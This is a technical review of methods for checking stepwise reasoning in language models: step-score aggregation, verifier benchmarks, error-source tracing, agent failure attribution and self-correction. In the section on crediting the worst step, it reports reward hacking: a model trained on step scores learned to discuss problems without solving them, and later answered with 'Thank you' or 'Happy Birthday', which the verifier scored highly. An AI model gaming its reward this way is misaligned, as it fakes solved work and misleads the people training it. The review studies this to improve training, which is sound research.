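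The right rule for combining step scores depends on what a score means. If each score is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the chance that the whole solution is right. But if a verifier is trained on labels like those of Uesato and colleagues, each score already covers all the steps so far. Its last score is therefore its estimate for the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count the chance of error in early steps repeatedly. The last score is also the natural choice for a prospects verifier, because it estimates the chance that the final answer is right.

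If each score is the chance that a step is right, the minimum is the most optimistic estimate of the chance that all five steps are right, because that chance can't be higher than the lowest score. By the rule that Adams and Levine used for premises, it also can't be lower than 1 minus the sum of the steps' chances of being wrong. This gives a range from 0.5 to 0.9 for the even solution and exactly 0.6 for the uneven one, since only one of its steps is in doubt. Using the minimum for the even solution assumes that its five steps are either all right or all wrong. That would be correct if, for example, they all relied on the same reading of the question. Using the product instead assumes that the errors are independent.

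All of these rules ignore the structure of the argument. A score of 0.6 for the remark about the café would lower Anna's total as much as the same score for the train time.

The product and the minimum also assume that a mistake is permanent. Gan and colleagues trained a verifier to estimate two probabilities for each step: that it breaks reasoning that was sound until then, and that it repairs reasoning that was already broken. The chance that the reasoning is sound after a step is then

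sound after = sound before × (1 − break) + unsound before × repair

If the repair probability is always zero, the chance that the reasoning is sound is the product of the (1 − break) terms. Suppose a step has an 80% chance of breaking sound reasoning, and the next step has a 50% chance of repairing any damage and adds no risk of its own. The chance that the reasoning is sound falls to 0.2, then rises to 0.6, whereas the product rule would leave it at 0.2. Scoring steps by both break and repair probabilities improved results over the established verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6% when the scores guided a search through partial solutions, and by 2.1% in reinforcement learning.

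### Crediting the worst step in training

In reinforcement learning, adding up step scores can eventually train a model to discuss problems without solving them. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution with three steps that only discuss how to approach the problem, followed by six that try to solve it but contain mistakes. Discussion is easy to get right, so the first three steps score well. Under the usual rule, a step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later ones, and training with this rule makes discussion more likely and solving less likely.

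Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that step's score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. To do this without rewriting the training code, they gave low scores much more weight before adding them up:

new score of step i = score of step i × exp(−score of step i / T) / Σ exp(−score of step j / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all steps j, and T is 0.1. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would add up to 2.0 before the transformation, but after it they add up to about 0.20, almost exactly the lowest score.

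With summed step scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 its average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to about 30. With the minimum step score, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and matched the accuracy of training on final answers in about 30% of the training steps. Step scores alone raised the average to 49.3, and final answers alone raised it to 48.3. However, the five results printed for the step-score run average 48.3, so the two may have tied. The best run combined step scores with correct answers for a tenth of the problems and reached 53.3.

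This is good evidence against summing, but weaker evidence for the combined method. Most of the combined method's lead comes from one 40-question contest set, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% against 60% for the other two. On the remaining four benchmarks, its average was less than a point higher. It also led by two to three points on the two other models in the study. All figures are from the best version saved during training, so they are somewhat inflated.

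Taking the minimum delayed exploitation of the verifier but did not prevent it. Around training step 270, the model in the run that used only step scores began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The verifier read solutions from left to right and scored each step without information about whether anything followed, so it gave these replies high scores. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns that models trained directly on step scores learn the verifier's flaws.

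A verifier's judgments can nonetheless replace known answers in some training runs. Rahman and colleagues had their verifier analyze every step of a solution and then judge the whole, and they used that verdict as the training reward. The model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when they trained the same base model with rewards based on the correct answers. They also had to deal with models exploiting the verifier.

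Crediting the minimum step score concentrates training on a single step, the one the verifier scores lowest, but the conclusion may not depend on that step.

### How accurate are step verifiers?

The standard test is ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues built from 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. A verifier has to identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. The benchmark covers only the first error because it is hard to judge whether a later step is correct if it follows validly from a wrong value. At least three experts labeled each solution, and the team discarded the roughly 30% on which too few experts agreed.

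The score balances two abilities, finding errors and leaving sound work alone:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed solutions) × (accuracy on sound solutions) / (sum of the two)

A verifier gets credit for a flawed solution only if it identifies exactly the right step. A verifier that approves everything scores 0% on flawed solutions and 100% on sound ones, so its F1 is 0. One that scores 50% on flawed solutions and 90% on sound ones has an F1 of 64.

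| Verifier | Year | How it learned to judge steps | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 2023 | Labels from continuations | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 2024 | Human labels | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Instructions only | 61.9 |
| ScalePRM, 14B | 2025 | Majority of 16 checks | 67.5 |
| GPRM, 14B | 2026 | Another model's analyses, then reinforcement learning | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 2025 | Filtered automatic labels | 78.3 |
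| o1-mini | 2024 | Instructions only | 87.9 |

The gap between the top two rows fits the argument that a step's prospects are a poor substitute for its correctness, although the verifier trained on human labels also started from a newer and stronger model. General reasoning ability also matters a great deal. OpenAI's o1-mini was not specially trained to verify steps, yet it outscored every trained verifier in the table, including GPRM, which came out two years later.

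GPRM improves on earlier small verifiers partly by reading the steps that come after the one it is judging. In *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a version that could not see later steps named the wrong step as the first error in 38% of cases, compared with 16% for a version that could. Many of the first version's mistakes were false alarms about exploratory steps that later reasoning justified.

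The best figures for a current frontier model come from Theron's study, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to label errors and first tested it on 200 ProcessBench solutions. The model found the exact first error in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and accepted 97 of 100 error-free ones, for an F1 of about 91. Nine of its 15 misses were off by one step. In a separate blind check of 30 solutions from the study, Theron agreed with the model's choice of step in 28.

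The test was easier than the full benchmark because Claude Opus 5.5 was given the reference solution and the correct answer, and all 200 solutions came from the two easier sets, grade-school problems and MATH. In 2024, o1-mini scored 93 on the first set and 89 on the second without that help. The comparison is not evidence that verifiers have stopped improving, because with only 100 flawed solutions, the true rate of exact hits could be anywhere from about 77% to 91%. The labels may also limit how high a verifier can score. The first three experts all agreed on only 67% of the flawed grade-school solutions and 59% of those from MATH, so some of the model's misses may be cases where a reasonable reader would choose the neighboring step.

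### Proofs from olympiads

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on much harder material. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended, with no short answer to compare against. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked a step wrong if it lacked sufficient justification or built on an earlier mistake. By this strict standard, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

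Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 at finding the first error. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5 because it accepted almost everything. Judging from its published scores, it passed about 98% of the sound solutions and located about 1% of the first errors.

The best verifiers were much better at detecting an error than at locating it. GPT-5 had an F1 of 89.5 for deciding whether a solution contained any error and 69.7 for naming the first one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5 and 52.5. These results date from October 2025, and newer models are considerably stronger at mathematics, so the scores are out of date. Naming the first wrong step will always be at least as hard as detecting an error, because a verifier that can name the step can also tell that the solution contains an error.

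### Strict and lenient verifiers

Verifiers with the same F1 score can make opposite mistakes. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier under-critical if it accepts a flawed solution and over-critical if it rejects a sound one. In one under-critical case, a solution wrongly simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, and the small model Qwen3-8B repeated the line and approved it.

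The team suspected the verdict was often settled before the model wrote its analysis. They collected the model's activations just before it analyzed wrong steps, and averaged them separately for cases where it went on to accept the step and cases where it rejected it. They then subtracted the acceptance average from the rejection average. Adding this difference to the activations during a new check made the model stricter. In the example, it now recalculated the bandages and got x + 59. A verifier's written analysis may justify a verdict that the analysis did not produce, as can happen when models explain their own answers.

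Making the verifier stricter on every solution found more errors but also rejected more sound solutions. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues used a probe to estimate whether each solution was correct, then made the verifier more lenient on those that were likely correct and stricter on the rest. On ProcessBench, Qwen3-1.7B's F1 was 3.7 points higher with this method than with a majority vote over repeated checks, and the method used a quarter of the computation.

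The wording of the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) gave one model different prompts for judging competition proofs. With a general prompt adapted from ProcessBench, it accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter prompt raised that share to 58%, but the model then rejected 13% of the correct proofs. The team also found that judging each step separately did not improve the verdict on the whole proof, though an earlier study had reported that it did.

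Training made the judge stricter too, without clearly making it better at mathematics. After reinforcement learning on labeled proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. Mahdavi and colleagues then tested the judge on problems with numerical answers, where they could check its verdicts without relying on human graders. The share of accepted solutions that had the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, while the judge went from accepting 67% of all solutions with the right answer to accepting 17%. They suspect that the judge had mainly learned to spot missing justifications and other faults of style.

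## Is the first visible mistake the one that matters?

A verifier that reads a solution from the top can accept the step that contains the mistake and reject a later one. Suppose a jacket costs $120 after a 20% discount, the question is what it cost before, and a model writes:

1. The discount was 20%, so the old price was 20% higher than the new one.
2. 20% of $120 is $24.
3. So the jacket used to cost $144.
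4. Taking 20% off $144 gives the sale price, $115.20.

Step 1 is wrong. The shop took 20% off the old price, so $120 is 80% of it, and the jacket used to cost $150. But step 1 sounds reasonable, and the arithmetic in steps 2 and 3 is correct. Step 4 is the first to openly conflict with the question, so a verifier may well reject it, although rewriting it would leave the answer at $144. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, distinguish the source of an error, here step 1, from its exposure, the point where it becomes noticeable.

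*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which Qwen3-8B split a logic puzzle into two cases. At step 90 it made a deduction that contradicted the case it was working on, and at step 112 it correctly abandoned that case. A process reward model missed step 90 and flagged step 112. Annotators reviewed flagged steps from three kinds of task and confirmed that only 9% of the process reward model's were unsupported deductions, compared with 78% of those flagged by the ARBOR program, which tracks what the model has assumed and established. The comparison is uneven because the process reward model was trained on mathematics solutions, while ARBOR had the rules of each puzzle built in.

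### Mapping what each step relies on

One remedy is to record which earlier steps each step uses. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. It defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to check that step.

1. Ask a language model which earlier steps each step relies on.
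2. Check each step's mathematics in isolation, then check whether the step is consistent with its premises, leaving out the rest of the solution.
3. Follow the links. If a step passes its own checks but has a wrong premise, mark it as an accumulation error. A mistake that begins in the step itself is a native error.

For the jacket, the ideal result is a native error in step 1, accumulation errors in steps 3 and 4, and no error in step 2. The annotators who labeled solutions for Uesato and colleagues would have marked step 2 as incorrect too, because it comes after a major mistake. But PARC can only trace an error back to a step that its own checks have rejected, so the links don't help if those checks accept step 1.

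Models are fairly good at finding premises. On four sets of math problems, Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98% of them, though 19% to 30% of what it listed were not premises. Mukherjee and colleagues consider missing a premise worse than including an extra one, because the verifier then lacks something it needs. Checking each step against only its premises made error identification 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate.

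PARC treats all premises as linked, so one wrong premise is enough for an accumulation error. This rule is too strict when a step has two independent reasons, as Anna's conclusion does once she adds that a friend takes the same train every day.

In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the dependencies between steps to decide the order of checking. Their verifier checks a step only after all its premises have passed, and it stops at the first failure. They tested it on number triangles, in which adding each pair of neighboring numbers gives the next row, until one number is left. A triangle with eight starting numbers requires 28 additions, and in about half the triangles they changed one digit in one sum. When Qwen2.5-72B read a whole triangle of this size at once, its F1 (a score that balances finding first errors against accepting sound work) was 49.5. When it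 checked each sum separately, seeing only the two numbers that went into it, its F1 was 98.1.

Ordinary prose doesn't mark which steps depend on which, so for written solutions Fang and colleagues treat each paragraph as one unit and show the verifier all the earlier paragraphs. The verifier reads forward without a graph. This method beat PARC by 6 to 12 points in all six comparisons on ProcessBench, and they think this is because models extract premises from prose unreliably. On the olympiad problems, it raised Qwen2.5-32B's F1 from 35.9 for a single reading to 65.2. Llama 3.3 70B also improved, from 46.0 to 60.5, but it accepted only 65% of the sound solutions, down from 90%. Because the method stops at the first rejection, it would still flag step 4 in the jacket example if it had accepted step 1.

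*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) checks reasoning with a solver, a program that works out whether one logical formula follows from others. A language model translates each step into a formula. If the formula doesn't follow from what is already established, the model looks for a missing premise in the question, a source document or common knowledge, and the solver checks the step again.

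In an example from Feng and colleagues, a child qualifies for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the model must decide whether he qualifies in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18" follows only after the model adds the rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. A step can fail because it contradicts what has already been established, because the model finds no premise that supports it (they call this "ungrounded"), or because it can't be translated into formal logic. They write that a false claim that Charlie is at most 15 would be a contradiction. But the added rule only limits his age to 18 or less, so he could still be 15, and the solver should find the claim ungrounded.

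Writing out missing premises can help find the source of an error. Step 1 of the jacket solution depends on the rule that a price that fell by 20% used to be 20% higher, and this rule is easier to doubt once someone has stated it. A contradiction is less informative, because it shows only that at least one statement is false. VeriCoT attributes the contradiction to the newest statement, which would be step 4 in the jacket solution.

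Many chains that reach the right answer also fail the solver's check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chains passed 45% of the time on logic puzzles, 25% on biomedical questions and 15% on tax law, although 76% to 81% of its answers were right. On the biomedical questions, answers from chains that passed were right 84% of the time, hardly more than the 81% for all chains. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the solver's proof covers only the formulas. The language model may have mistranslated a step into a formula or supplied a false premise.

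### Tracing a failure back to its source

Wang and colleagues use later steps as evidence about earlier ones. Their method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), needs no training.

1. For each step, ask a model whether it follows from the question and the steps accepted so far. If not, flag it.
2. If it does follow, ask whether it is a valid basis for the next step.
3. Where a step has support but doesn't fit the next one, split the two into smaller pieces and check again. Flag the step only if the conflict remains.
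4. Stop at the first flag. Ask the model for up to five possible sources anywhere in the solution, and keep the flagged step among them.
5. Rewrite each candidate, then test whether the new version follows from the earlier steps and fits the next one.
6. Show the model the candidates, the flagged position and the results of the trial repairs, and have it choose the source.

For the jacket, step 3 appears to follow from the first two steps, but it implies a sale price of $115.20, while the question gives $120. Using PRO, the model would probably flag step 3 and then consider step 1 as a possible source of the error. The trial repair could mislead here because it leaves step 2 as written. Once step 1 correctly states that the new price is 80% of the old one, there is no reason to calculate 20% of $120 in step 2, so the repaired step 1 may fail the test. The model can still choose step 1, because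 the test result is only one piece of evidence in PRO.

Wang and colleagues prove that checking each step against the next never delays the first alarm. The same is true of any extra test, because it can add alarms but not remove them. The proof doesn't show that an earlier alarm is in the right place.

The researchers compared PRO with holistic checking, in which a model reads the whole solution once. They tested both methods on ProcessBench's 400 solutions to grade-school math problems and on 450 pieces of medical reasoning, half of which contained an error they had planted. The table shows the share of flawed solutions in which each method correctly identified the first error, and the share of sound solutions it accepted.

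| Model and test | First error found, holistic | First error found, PRO | Sound work accepted, holistic | Sound work accepted, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, grade school | 45.9% | 68.1% | 98.5% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, grade school | 65.7% | 76.8% | 93.3% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, grade school | 80.7% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grade school | 68.6% | 70.5% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
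| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | 17.8% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, medical | 27.1% | 38.2% | 84.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, medical | 44.9% | 42.2% | 33.3% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, medical | 11.6% | 27.1% | 95.6% | 86.7% |

PRO found more first errors than holistic checking in six of the eight comparisons. With DeepSeek-V3.2, holistic checking tied on the grade-school problems and did better on the medical ones, though it also rejected two thirds of the sound medical reasoning. The other three models rejected more sound medical reasoning with PRO than with holistic checking. For Qwen2.5-32B, these wrong rejections offset the gain in errors found, and it judged 56% of the 450 cases correctly with PRO, compared with 58% with holistic checking. Wang and colleagues' main measure, F1, penalizes a verifier that rarely finds errors, so Qwen2.5-32B scores higher with PRO, at about 51 compared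 with 30.

PRO gained little over Graph of Verification on the grade-school problems, where their F1 scores were within about a point of each other with all four models. The parts of PRO also depend heavily on each other. With Qwen2.5-32B, the full method found 68% of first errors. Removing the check against the next step, the closer inspection and the choice among candidates lowered this to 56%, but removing only the choice among candidates lowered it further, to 45%. The earlier alarms evidently do harm unless a later stage corrects them.

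On number triangles, PRO's lead over Graph of Verification grew with the size of the triangle, reaching 56.5 to 46.6 for eight starting numbers. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that PRO helps most when errors carry through many later steps. I doubt the test can show that, because anyone who sees the two numbers being added can tell at once that a sum is wrong, so the error is already visible at the step where it is made.

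Their medical example, about a ten-year-old boy with diabetes, fits the idea better, though not perfectly. Step 2 contains the planted error, an unsupported claim about the cause, and the next two steps are plausible. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a diuretic. Graph of Verification identified step 5 as the error, while PRO correctly identified step 2. But it is hard to see how a mistaken claim about the cause would lead to confusing insulin with a diuretic, so these may be two separate errors.

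### Judging all the steps together

Instead of reading in either direction, a program can look for the combination of true and false steps that makes the most sense as a whole. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, treat the truth of each step as an unknown and give every possible set of true/false labels a score:

score = P(labels | question, solution) × P(correct answer | question, solution, labels)

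Both probabilities come from a language model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives a probability of 0.10 to the labels that reject only step 4 of the jacket solution, and 0.04 to those that reject steps 1, 3 and 4. Rejecting only step 4 gives little reason to answer $150, so the probability of that answer is 0.02. Rejecting steps 1, 3 and 4 raises it to 0.30. Multiplying each pair of probabilities gives scores of 0.002 and 0.012, so the labels that include the source of the error score higher despite their lower initial probability.

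A solution with 20 steps has more than a million possible sets of labels. The search therefore starts from a reasonable guess and flips one label at a time. It always keeps a flip that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, which helps it escape dead ends.

On logic problems, the search labeled 91% to 96% of steps correctly with four small models, while the best prompting method for each model labeled 54% to 69% correctly. On grade-school math, the ranges were 61% to 75% for the search and 57% to 70% for prompting. The search needs the correct answer, so it can't check a solution when the answer is unknown. Kim and colleagues use its labels to train a model that judges steps without the answer, and they report similar accuracy.

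If an error makes no difference to the answer, as with Anna's guess about the café, labeling it false hardly changes the probability of the correct answer. The score then depends on the model's initial assessment of that step. So the method is best at finding errors that affect the answer, even though it is meant to judge whether every step is true.

### When the steps are actions

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching the web, editing code or changing a booking, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Its steps include actions as well as statements, so it can cause lasting damage, but it can also notice a mistake and undo it.

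The first error is often unimportant. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators read 50 failed runs. The annotators found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run. Each run already had one error labelled as the cause of its failure. Of the other 331 errors, the agents later repaired 62%. Another 31% persisted to the end, and 7% were never repaired but did no harm. In one harmless case, an agent counted four search results as two but never used the number.

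A model should look for the decisive error, the one whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 2025, was an early test of whether models can find this error, and it is still hard. Qi and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to identify the decisive step in each run. The models named the exact step in 12% to 28% of the 58 hand-crafted runs and 29% to 47% of the 126 algorithm-generated runs.

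TrajDebug, the method Qi and colleagues propose, first lists every conflict between a step and the instructions, the earlier history, the results of the agent's actions, or another part of the same step. It must quote both sides of each conflict. It then groups conflicts that concern the same thing and discards errors that the agent resolved easily or that had no visible effect on the outcome. A language model chooses the decisive error from the rest.

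In one run, an airline customer with $200 to spend wanted to change a booking and perhaps upgrade to business class. At step 25, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight for $152, although the airline requires the same class on all flights in a booking. The trouble became visible when the payment failed. The agent treated the failure as a payment problem, tried other ways to pay, and finally handed the customer to a human. TrajDebug found nine errors in the run. The earliest was at step 9, where the agent searched for flights outside the hours the customer wanted, but this was harmless because the agent still found a suitable flight on the next turn. TrajDebug picked step 25 as the error that mattered, as the annotators had.

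Across seven sets of runs, TrajDebug named the exact step 34.1% of the time on average. Qwen3-235B, the model TrajDebug used, scored 25.7% when asked directly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the seven models asked directly, scored 31.3%. TrajDebug's advantage was clearest on long programming runs, where it scored 24.4%, compared with 17.4% for the best direct answers. On customer-service runs, it scored about the same as Gemini.

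*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,243 failed web searches by eight models, with an average of 73 messages each. In its method, a model reads each run as a whole, works backward from any condition in the question that the answer doesn't satisfy, and works forward from a plan of what the question required. In a final pass, a model rereads the messages around each proposed step and chooses between the steps on the evidence, not by majority vote.

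In this test with GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor identified the exact step of the decisive error in 44.9% of runs, and a step within the short range that annotators considered acceptable in 58.7%. Reading the run once scored lower, at 38.3% and 51.9%. Going through the run message by message and stopping at the first error that seemed decisive was the least accurate method, at 31.3% and 45.5%. It also used the most input text, about twelve times as much as a single reading.

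A more practical test is to correct the named step and see if the search then succeeds. Liang and colleagues took 213 failed searches by Kimi-K2.6 on new questions and restarted each from the step SearchAuditor had named, adding its advice on what to do differently. Of these, 17.4% succeeded, compared with 9.4% when restarted from scratch. Only 5.6% succeeded when restarted from the same step with just a general hint to think carefully, so knowing where to restart was of little use without knowing what had gone wrong.

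### Is the earliest error the decisive one?

In the jacket solution, the first error is also the decisive one, because the answer depends on it and nothing later corrects it. In the airline run, the first and decisive errors are 16 steps apart. They can also differ in a short argument, as they did when Anna had both the interview time and the train time wrong.

The definition researchers use for agents blurs this difference. Qi and colleagues, following the Who&When study, call an error decisive if the run would have succeeded with that step corrected and everything afterward going correctly too. Taken literally, this covers nearly every error, because if the rest of the run goes well, correcting any mistake leads to success as long as success was still possible. This includes mistakes the agent later repaired itself. The earliest decisive error would then almost always be the first error.

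The instructions to annotators prevent this by excluding errors that the agent later corrected or that never affected the outcome. Annotators then choose the earliest remaining error. This is a convention for choosing between several errors that each contributed to the failure, and it doesn't show that the chosen one did the most harm.

People often agree on the result, but they agree less on long runs. Qi and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.91 for customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for programming runs, which averaged 120. The annotators had seen suggestions from three models beforehand, which may have made their answers more similar.

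The figure for programming runs also leaves out the hardest cases, the 24 of 110 labeled runs on which no two of the three annotators chose the same step. On the remaining 86, pairs of annotators agreed 67% of the time. Including the 24 would lower this to about 52%. Even so, the annotators agreed with each other far more often than TrajDebug agreed with them, so ambiguous labels can't explain most of its misses.

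SearchAuditor's test has no figure for agreement between labelers, because only one person labeled each run. Liang and colleagues discarded runs in which several independent errors seemed equally important. Because neighboring steps were sometimes equally good answers, they accepted a range around each decisive step, which averaged 4.3 messages.

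## Can a model find the mistake in its own reasoning?

To correct its own work, a model must notice that something is wrong, locate the step where it went wrong, and repair that step. In the jacket problem, a model notices the trouble if it sees that 20% off $144 is $115.20, when the sale price was $120. It locates the error if it traces the mismatch back to step 1, and repairs it if it then works out that $120 is 80% of the old price and answers $150. A model can manage one of these tasks and fail at the next. It may see the mismatch without knowing which step to change, or know that step 1 is wrong and replace it with another wrong rule.

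### What the early studies found

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to summarize some aspect of a text, to answer yes or no on whether a summary had a flaw, and to describe the flaw. Each model learned these tasks together, so the knowledge it used to judge a summary should also have been available when it wrote a critique. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. People who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws. Larger models criticized their own summaries better than smaller ones did, even though the flaws in their summaries were harder to find. But the gap between the models' critiques and their more accurate yes-or-no judgments did not clearly narrow with size. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large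 models may have knowledge of flaws that they do not express in their critiques.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the known answers to decide when to stop, so a model never had the chance to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues tested the procedure with and without the known answers. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with them and fell to 38.1% after one review without them. On grade-school math, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two reviews without them.

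Even the gain to 89.7% is weak evidence of self-correction. Each question had five options, and the models got up to two more tries. A model that picked two of the four remaining options at random would fix half of its wrong answers and reach about 88%.

The losses also depended on the wording of the request. GPT-4-Turbo lost 3.5 percentage points on 200 math problems when the prompt told it to report any serious problems, but only half a point (one problem) when told to verify its answer and explain. No wording that Huang and colleagues tried produced a gain.

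Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models could find mistakes and correct them, to learn which ability was missing. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of simple task, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. The annotators agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, identified the right step, or correctly reported no mistake, 53% of the time. PaLM 2, the only model checking its own work, did so about 25% of the time.

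For the repair test, a program kept the steps before the marked mistake and had PaLM 2 write the mistaken step again, up to eight times, until it differed from the original. PaLM 2 then finished the solution. This fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a randomly chosen step fixed 5% to 22%.

The paper's title therefore overstates the model's ability to correct mistakes, since most wrong answers stayed wrong even when the location of the mistake was given. PaLM 2 also only had to try again from a sound starting point, which takes the same ability as solving the problem in the first place and doesn't require understanding the mistake. The marked location revealed both that there was a mistake and where it was.

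### Writing one thought at a time

Models may locate errors better if their reasoning is divided into clearly separate steps. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* with a method called Thought-ICS. They used eight open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and gpt-oss families, with 3 to 120 billion parameters. They also used six benchmarks covering competition math, word problems, everyday knowledge and graduate-level science, with 100 problems from each except one contest set of 40.

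1. Ask the model for its next reasoning step only: one observation, calculation or deduction. Add it to the text and ask again, until the model gives an answer.
2. Check the answer, either against the known answer or by asking the model whether it is right.
3. If the answer fails the check, show the model its numbered thoughts and ask for the first mistaken one.
4. Delete that thought and everything after it, and let the model continue from there.
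5. Repeat until an answer passes, the model cannot find a mistake, or the attempts run out.

For comparison, the same models wrote an ordinary chain of thought and then quoted the passage they believed to be wrong.

Step 2 uses the known answers to detect wrong ones, so the model doesn't have to notice its own mistakes, and the experiment tests the other two abilities. Models using Thought-ICS went back to a point before the first error in 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% for ordinary chains of thought, where they tended to pick a passage that was too late. Models were two to four times as likely to reach the correct answer from an error-free beginning as from one that still contained the mistake. Thought-ICS improved accuracy by 20–40% over ordinary chains of thought, although part of that gain came from writing one thought at a time, before any correction.

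The 60–80% counts every case in which the reasoning before the chosen thought contained no errors, even if the model chose a thought earlier than the first error. A model that always named its first thought would therefore score 100%. The larger models did not simply pick early thoughts, since their choices clustered around the reference location. Smaller models missed the first error more often.

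The reference locations are uncertain because they came from three other models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. All three chose the same step in 51% of the solutions and were within one step of each other in 74%. When they disagreed, Samanta and colleagues used the earliest location, which makes the test harder for the model. For ordinary chains of thought, the three agreed only 58% of the time, with locations within a tenth of the solution's length of each other counted as agreement. The 30–45% figure is therefore even less certain. Picking a number from a list is also easier than quoting the right passage, so some of the advantage may come from numbering the thoughts rather than from writing them separately.

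An earlier version of *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* said that models locate errors reliably, but the later conference version says only that they do so more reliably than in ordinary chains of thought.

### When nobody says that the answer is wrong

Without the known answers, the model must decide for itself whether its answer needs correcting. Samanta and colleagues tried a single check and three ways of combining nine checks.

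| The loop treats an answer as wrong if | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers left alone | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single check rejects it | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| any of nine checks rejects it | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| most of nine checks reject it | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| all nine checks reject it | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

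The last two columns are shares of different groups, so the net effect depends on how often the model was right initially. If it got 60 of 100 problems right, a single check would make about 6.5 correct answers wrong and fix about 2.5 wrong ones, leaving it with 56 right. At these rates, the loop would help only a model that was right less than 36% of the time. Combining nine checks changed the balance between missed errors and false alarms but didn't improve it much.

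When the model kept rejecting its work, or rejected it without finding a mistake, the loop spoiled a correct first answer more often than not. In runs where the model eventually accepted an answer, the loop spoiled 2.5% of the correct first answers and fixed 6.4% of the wrong ones. In runs where the model rejected its answer but then could not find a mistaken thought, the loop spoiled 51.3% and fixed 2.0%. In runs where the model used up all its attempts, the loop spoiled 77.4% and fixed 5.4%.

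As a safeguard, the program discards the corrections in those two situations and returns the model's original answer. With this rule, the loop fixed more answers than it spoiled after nearly every round. It also beat the established self-correction methods Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification on every model except the smallest, Llama 3B. Samanta and colleagues designed the rule after seeing how often each kind of ending spoiled an answer, apparently on the same problems, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

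The safeguard does not make the model better at noticing errors. The team reports that larger models were better at locating errors but not at checking their own work, so noticing errors is the bottleneck. They also leave open whether the method is self-correction or just a well-organized way of trying again.

### Its own mistake or someone else's?

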